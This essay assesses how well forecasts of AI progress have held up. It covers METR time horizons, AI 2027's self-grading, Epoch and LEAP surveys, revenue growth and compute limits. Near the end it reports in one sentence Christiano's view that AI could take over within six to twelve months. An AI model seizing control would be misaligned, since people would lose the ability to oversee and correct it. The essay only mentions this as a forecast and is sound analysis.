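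Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also took percentages too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success.

### Where company leaders were too early

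Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. For example, OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents". According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an 80,000 Hours guide that Todd wrote and updated in October 2026, people were mocking the phrase by the end of that year. But a few months later, many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful.

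Other leaders' forecasts were further off. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts four misses among its five settled forecasts. They include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. One of Anthropic's boldest forecasts, powerful AI by early 2027, is still unsettled, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put its chance at around 6%.

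Todd's rule multiplies the predicted wait by one to three. In January 2025 Amodei expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years. Nobody has tested the rule over so long a period, but if it held, they would arrive between early 2027 and early 2034.

### How much the scoring can show

The rows in Todd's table are not all independent tests. The scores in mathematics and programming, the time horizon and probably much of the revenue rose because developers learned to train models to reason, so anyone who underestimated that one change would have been too low on every row it affected. Nearly all forecasts of internet traffic had also proved too low by the end of 1996, just before growth slowed.

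In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing school essays and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predictions about six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right".

The time-horizon row is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, when the starting figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most panellists had therefore forecast that the figure would double over eight months, when it had already doubled. But the experts' median was 3.4 hours, and in September the best models were still at about three hours. The newest models have probably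 passed 3.4 hours since then.

The results also depend on who made the forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made about a year ahead. These people were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
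|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
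| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were good, though its SWE-bench forecast was too high. Its FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd later made for the end of 2026. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong for people who already expected rapid progress. Simple extrapolation also did well elsewhere. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute extended a trend to predict that AI would match superforecasters on its forecasting test in November 2026, give or take about a year. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that models had probably done so by July.

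Predicting benchmark scores well doesn't show whose AGI date to believe. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected such machines later. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires.

Developers also try to score well on benchmarks, which could make progress look faster than it is. Several forecasters gave this as a reason to expect a high SWE-bench score, but the score was lower than they predicted. Predictions about the wider world are a useful check because developers have less control over the outcome. Revenue rose much faster than respondents to Epoch's survey expected, and public concern rose much more slowly. In a less commercial example, *Hurtling through 2026* listed playing a video game as well as a typical ten-year-old among the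 tasks AI probably wouldn't manage in 2026. In June, Fable finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours.

### What revenue adds

Annualised revenue is a company's recent income scaled up to a full year. The 421 forecasters' estimates were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure, but they also underestimated growth. The more optimistic forecasters expected revenue to triple, which would have taken the three companies from their true starting point of about $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold in a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that revenue across the leading AI companies grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026.

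At that last rate, $100 billion would become $10 trillion in about 2.7 years. The guide suggests that AI that earned that much would probably be close to AGI, since $10 trillion is nearly a tenth of the world's output. But revenue could reach that level only if AI could already do a large share of office work, so the extrapolation assumes what it is supposed to show. The revenue recorded so far is better evidence, because it shows that customers find present models useful enough to pay for, which a benchmark can't show.

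### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. It contained enough dated figures for its authors to grade it by calculating how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5% rather than the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months late. Averaging by category gives an overall pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75% or more, because nearly half of them concerned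 computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario, which predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The new grading also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that the scenario had overestimated.

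Critics argued that the average obscured the most important number, the uplift to AI research (how much AI speeds it up), which had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. In the comments on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the scenario's forecasters told the article's writer that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. They had overestimated it in early 2025, before METR's experiment found that AI was slowing programmers down.

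By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) based this on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. But if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the increase, AI alone makes progress less than 1.45 times as fast.

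Another reader of the newsletter made the better objection to the grading, which is that early success doesn't confirm AI 2027's later predictions. The scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden leap after that. For example, at the end of 2025, METR's 80% time horizon was almost exactly on a path consistent with the scenario. That path reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but in September the best models managed about three hours. Even at the easier 50% standard, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is only about one week.

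### How the authors moved their own dates

The group that wrote the scenario has revised its AGI forecasts many times. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), a post from the group, lists the years by which two of its members thought AGI had an even chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
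|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

When they published AI 2027, both men's median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027. They set the scenario in the single period they considered most likely, but their medians were later because AGI could also take much longer. Some newspapers compared the scenario's date with the medians the two men gave afterward, and so overstated how far they had pushed back their forecasts.

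Their dates did move later during 2025, by two years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. They had corrected errors in their first model, taken METR's experiment into account and built a second model that gave later dates. In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the faster trend since 2024 continued. In November all the forecasters behind the latest update thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would more likely than not arrive in 2027. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

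Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, and better than Simon's refusal to admit a missed date. But the group moved its dates by several years and then back within about 18 months, so any single date from it can be trusted only to within several years at best.

### What distinguishes a spurt from a lasting trend

Rapid growth can be real but temporary. US internet backbone traffic rose 92-fold in 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling every year. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to about a working week in late 2026, roughly 60-fold in nearly two years. The faster ECI trend began in September 2024, so by November 2026 it had lasted only about two months longer than the traffic spurt. An observer could not tell from the size or length of the AI gains whether the rapid growth would last.

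New data can show that a trend has held so far. The old ECI trend rose 6 points a year and the new one 14, so the gap between them grows by 8 points a year. A typical score has a 90% interval of about 3.3 points either way, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 4.6 points either way if their errors are independent. The gap takes around seven months to reach that size and make the two trends clearly distinguishable. In March 2025, when Todd first published his guide, the new trend was about six months old, and a forecast halfway between the two was reasonable. That forecast was no longer reasonable by the end of the year, and Todd says he had corrected it by then.

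The same check would have shown during 1997 that the traffic spurt had ended, if the carriers had published their figures. AI observers are better placed because every major release comes with new scores. They would probably notice a slowdown within a year, though they couldn't use the check to predict one.

To judge how long rapid growth can last, forecasters have to ask what is driving it and how much of that driver is left. The surge in internet traffic came from households going online. Each household could do that only once, and modems limited how much data it could use. Someone in 1996 could have multiplied the likely number of users by the speed of their modems and found that ninefold annual growth couldn't last long.

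One driver of AI progress looks like a one-time gain. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning took a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now takes most of it. If its share rose from 1% to 50%, that change alone would multiply the computing power used for it by 50. An increase that large can't be repeated because the share can't exceed 100%, so from now on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computing power. On this reasoning, progress should already be slowing, but it had not slowed by November.

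According to the guide, researchers notice when one source of progress is running out and look for another. Larger training runs drove progress until about 2024, followed by reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and better software for agents. The next source may be help from AI itself. The internet's growth in the 1990s was different because no amount of research could have produced a second wave of first-time users. Still, the argument relies on only a few successful replacements, and the next search could fail.

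Independent measurements would also have helped, since the 100-day traffic claim came from a single company. In AI, three of the four measures that Epoch tested in April sped up, and so did revenue, which depends on customers rather than test designers. These measures aren't fully independent, because much of the revenue comes from the same coding ability that the benchmarks test. But it seems unlikely that all of them are wrong about the past two years.

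The current growth in computing power for AI will probably not last. The total available grows about threefold a year, partly because chipmakers have been switching production lines from phone chips to AI chips. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes nearly all of them. Once they have taken up the rest, growth will depend on new factories and on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours estimates that from 2029 chip output might grow only 20% a year. With a 30% annual gain in efficiency, computing power would grow about 1.56-fold a year, and an increase that now takes two years would take almost five.

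An observer in late 2024 could have seen that the main inputs to the faster trend had several years of growth left, though not known that the trend would last. That would have justified more confidence than most forecasters had, at least for the following two years. The same reasoning now supports extending the trend to about 2028 but not much beyond, unless AI does enough of its own research to offset the slower growth in chips.

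### Current timescales

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use "timelines" to mean when a system will have certain abilities, when it will affect the physical world, or when people will no longer be able to change the outcome. The table gives each forecast with the milestone it predicts.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI preferred to the best human researchers | likely in 2027 |
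| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | the same | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% within a few years, 70% before 2036 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2047, if before 2100 |
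| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | the same | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The figures from 80,000 Hours are rough, and Todd says they can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The survey then asked experts to assume this would happen and forecast the year. The median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

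Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date moves from 2050 to about 2057. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the estimate uses the midpoint of the experts' dates for those two probabilities. It is only approximate because it combines medians from different people.

Wording has made far larger differences in other surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents forecast the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. Such machines should be able to do every job, so part of that gap seems to come from how people respond to the question rather than from what they know about AI.

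LEAP also had trouble with the wording of an early question, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, leaving no good option for anyone who expected less. The answers also can't be read as probabilities, because 25% for "rapid" could come from someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it or from someone who sees a one-in-four chance that everyone will. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after this criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

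The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts some twenty years before LEAP's panel expects it to reach the 90th percentile. Beating top experts is harder, so the difference in definitions can't explain the gap. LEAP's conditions on price and on agreement among the panel might account for a few of those years. The date of the survey may matter more, because the panel answered before AI solved famous mathematics problems and before METR reported on Anthropic. Several well-known forecasters changed their minds after that report. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano, who long argued for a gradual takeoff, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

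Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, since the AI companies had been describing much the same pace for months. The panel's past answers suggest that its next ones will change less. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times moved their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 at most one level on a ten-level scale.

Sceptics give later dates, though some have moved closer to the optimists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2022 that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table does. Within months a model could correctly say what would happen to the object, and in 2025 LeCun said human-level AI was "several years" away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, still argues that it will take several decades. Epoch AI notes that he and Lifland differ mainly over how much can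 be learned from benchmarks about progress towards AGI, so even perfectly accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle their dispute.

The strongest case for a long wait for AGI, as 80,000 Hours presents it, is that AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones, because developers can't check answers to those quickly enough to train on them. People would then remain the bottleneck, and once AI had automated everything that is easy to check, revenue would level off and investment would fall. METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection, which counts against this view, but those tasks are still much tidier than most jobs. Todd thinks such obstacles could delay AGI until the late 2030s.
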